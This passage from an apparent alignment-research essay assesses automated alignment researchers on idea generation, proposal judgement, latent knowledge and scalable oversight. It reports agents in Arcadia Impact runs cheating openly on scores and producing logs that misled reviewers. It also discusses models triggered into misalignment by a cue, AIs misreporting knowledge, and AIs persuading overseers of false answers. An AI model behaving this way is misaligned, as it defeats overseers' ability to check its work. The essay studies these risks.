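| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 6.5 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 8.8 |
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 9 | 7 | 5.2 |
| *Conditional Misalignment* | 7 | 2 | 2.0 |

Results depended more on the paper than on the model. For example, Claude Fable 5 did no better than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 on any of the four papers. The models did well when the hidden experiments were natural extensions of the main finding, such as repeating it with other data or varying the amount of training.

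*Conditional Misalignment* was different. Its main finding was that models trained on a mixture of harmless recipes and recipes for poisonous fish seemed aligned on standard questions but gave misaligned answers when a prompt mentioned the sea. Five of the seven hidden experiments applied this finding to inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model on bad behaviour with an instruction that asks for it, so that the model does not behave badly without the instruction. No model suggested this connection. When the testers revealed one of the five experiments, three leading models proposed the remaining one most similar to it in about a quarter of their runs, but never proposed the two least similar.

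Inoculation prompting was already a known technique, so the missing step was to connect two existing lines of work. This fits the milder familiarity view. However, the instructions were to propose controls and follow-ups to the main finding, which may have discouraged more distant ideas. A proposal could also be good without matching the paper. GPT-5.5 suggested making the fish recipes harmless and the others poisonous, to test whether the effect was specific to fish. Zhong and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they compared proposals with later papers.

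### The dispute over the memorisation probe

To check that the models were not remembering the papers, the testers showed each one the shortened text and asked whether it recognised the paper or could recall the missing experiments. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 said they could for *Alignment Pretraining*, so the testers excluded both when counting how many of that paper's experiments the models had found between them.

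A critic pointed out that Haiku 4.5 came out in October 2025 and the paper in December, so the model could not have memorised it. The test's author accepted that the cutoff dates were wrong and that the two models might have invented their recollections.

For the next probe, the author gave the models only a paper's title and asked for the authors' surnames. Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 each named the same four of *Conditional Misalignment*'s five authors. But those four had worked together on a well-known 2025 paper about a closely related subject. For two of the other papers, the only correct guesses were common surnames such as Li and Wang.

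The critic recommended showing a model a paper's title and authors and asking for everything it can recall about the paper. Evaluators could run the same test on a model whose training ended before the paper existed, to measure how much a model can get right by guessing. Both sides thought memory had not affected the main results. The critic was more concerned about the small number of papers and runs, and about whether the testers had got the models to perform as well as they could.

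A model's claim to recognise a paper is weak evidence of contamination, especially if nobody has checked the claim against the release dates. For *Alignment Pretraining*, false alarms led to valid results being excluded from the comparison.

### Choosing between research proposals

An AAR without a benchmark would also have to decide which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell stronger AI safety proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals in response to research questions, many of them derived from 93 human proposals. Experienced researchers scored Claude's proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

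Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences matched an estimated 53% of the time, close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences they held with strong confidence after the discussions. The benchmark uses only pairs whose scores also differed by at least two points. Estimated human agreement on these 92 pairs is 77%.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between about 40% and 60%, so this result is barely distinguishable from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50%, although both were among the best on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues thought future models could close the gap. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. There was also some evidence that models give too much weight to how well a proposal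 fits its question.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not do clearly better than chance, as they should have if skill at scored tasks readily carried over to judging research. Opus 5 also scored no higher than Fable 5, even though it is newer. But the benchmark has too few pairs to rank the models reliably.

In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter objected that neither side had enough time. The commenter estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote little before answering and could not search the web. Both might have given different answers with more effort.

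The labels are also opinions about proposals that nobody has carried out. Experts could agree on a proposal that later fails, and a model that correctly disagreed with them would be marked wrong. Running a sample of the proposals would show whether experts or models better predict success, but it would take far more resources than collecting opinions.

### Eliciting what a model knows

"Eliciting latent knowledge" is the open problem of getting a model to report what it knows. A 2021 report by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, illustrates it with an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. A thief might replace the diamond with a picture that looks right on screen. The problem is how to train the AI to say that the diamond is gone if it can tell.

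The obvious method is to ask the AI questions and reward the answers that people judge correct. The AI could get a perfect score either by honestly reporting what it knows or by predicting what a person watching the camera would believe. The two strategies give different answers only when people are mistaken, and people would then reward the wrong answer.

The deception task in the AAR study avoids this difficulty, although it seems similar. MASK, the benchmark that the AARs optimised for in this task, treats a model's reply to a question in a neutral setting as its belief, and counts the model as deceptive if it contradicts that reply under pressure. A model that misreported its knowledge consistently, with and without pressure, would pass. The AARs closed 82% of the gap on a measure that takes for granted what the model knows, which is what researchers on latent knowledge want to find out.

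### Supervising more capable systems

Researchers can test scalable oversight methods, such as debate, on questions that experts can answer but laypeople cannot. Laypeople use the method to reach an answer, and experts then check it.

A method could work well in these experiments and still fail later. The gap between an expert and a much more capable AI may be larger than the gap between a layperson and an expert, and it may be different in kind. The AI may also persuade people of something false with arguments that weaker systems could not find.

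| | The ten tested failures | Eliciting what a model knows | Supervising more capable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Methods that already worked on the same or similar failures | Many proposals, none known to work when people cannot check the report | Proposals such as debate, tested mostly on questions with known answers |
| Benchmarks | Three to five per failure, and one held out | Stand-ins in which researchers know the truth | Stand-ins in which experts know the answer |
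| Means of checking | A program or judging model, after half an hour of training | None for the most important cases | None when even experts cannot judge the work |
| What a good score can miss | Behaviour outside the benchmarks, and damage to other abilities | A model that reports what people believe | A system that wins people over to a false answer |

A model will have read a lot about both open problems, but mostly proposals and arguments, and no method that leads to a known result. The AARs did well on sycophancy by converging on the most popular published method, but the same habit could be a weakness here, because five agents might spend a whole run on one approach that doesn't work. In the AAR study, agents working on jailbreaks and on concealed uncertainty did switch to a different kind of training, but only after it had scored better, so without a score they would need some other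 reason to switch.

Known and open problems also differ in how quickly experiments give results. An AAR could test a sycophancy method in half an hour and try many in one run. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them. They suggest training a model to forecast which experiments will succeed, so that AARs can focus on the most promising ones. That model would have few past results to learn from on an unfamiliar problem.

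### Which conclusions carry over

The safest inference from the ten failures is about other failures of the same kind. If researchers can describe a behaviour, have several benchmarks for it and can change it with a short training run, AARs will probably reduce it. They did so in all ten cases, on five different small models. This prediction covers only behaviour measured soon after training, because Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

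It is also reasonable to expect AARs to help with newly discovered failures if someone first builds good evaluations. They would have no published solution to follow, but they could try standard methods quickly and keep what works. None of the ten failures was a test of this, so the expectation rests on results from other fields, such as agents using less computing time than experts on the new machine-learning tasks.

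Parts of the open problems can also be turned into scored tasks, as the weak-to-strong study shows. Carlsmith argues that automated researchers could do a huge amount of work on testing and improving scalable oversight and detecting scheming. For example, an AAR could compare a hundred forms of debate on questions with known answers and find the one that helps laypeople most. This would be useful even if people still had to decide whether to trust the winner on harder questions.

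However, stand-ins like this need close attention. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three runs at Arcadia Impact in which agents worked on alignment questions by raising a score. The scores often didn't measure what the question was about, and agents misunderstood what the researchers wanted. Some agents cheated openly, and the researchers could not predict when. A run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled code changes, and people who looked through the logs often got the wrong idea of what the agents had done.

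None of these studies shows that AARs could solve either open problem. Better scores on the stand-ins would not show whether a method works when nobody knows the answer, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that mistakes about this could produce "catastrophically misleading safety cases". More successes on sycophancy or jailbreaks would not reduce this uncertainty much, because people can recognise those failures when they see them.

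The finding that AARs don't need human direction doesn't carry over to open problems either. In the AAR study, the benchmarks already defined what counted as progress. On an open problem, someone has to decide what to measure, and the TASTE results give little reason to leave that choice to current models.

Agents that do poorly on TASTE can still help with open problems, because a model that cannot pick the best of a hundred ideas can still generate them. In the test with hidden experiments, the models together found most of what the researchers had done in three of the four papers. Where experiments are easy to run, agents can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Poor judgement does more harm in work such as deciding what a test on today's models implies about future ones, because no experiment can show in time which answers are good.

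One experiment would be to have AARs develop an oversight method on questions where the supervisor is only slightly weaker than the system it supervises. Evaluators would then apply the method, unchanged, to questions where the gap is much larger and only the evaluators have the answers. If the method became steadily less reliable as the gap grew, success on the easier questions would be a poor guide to open problems. If it stayed reliable, developers would have better grounds for using it slightly beyond the point where experts can check the answers, but they would still be extrapolating.
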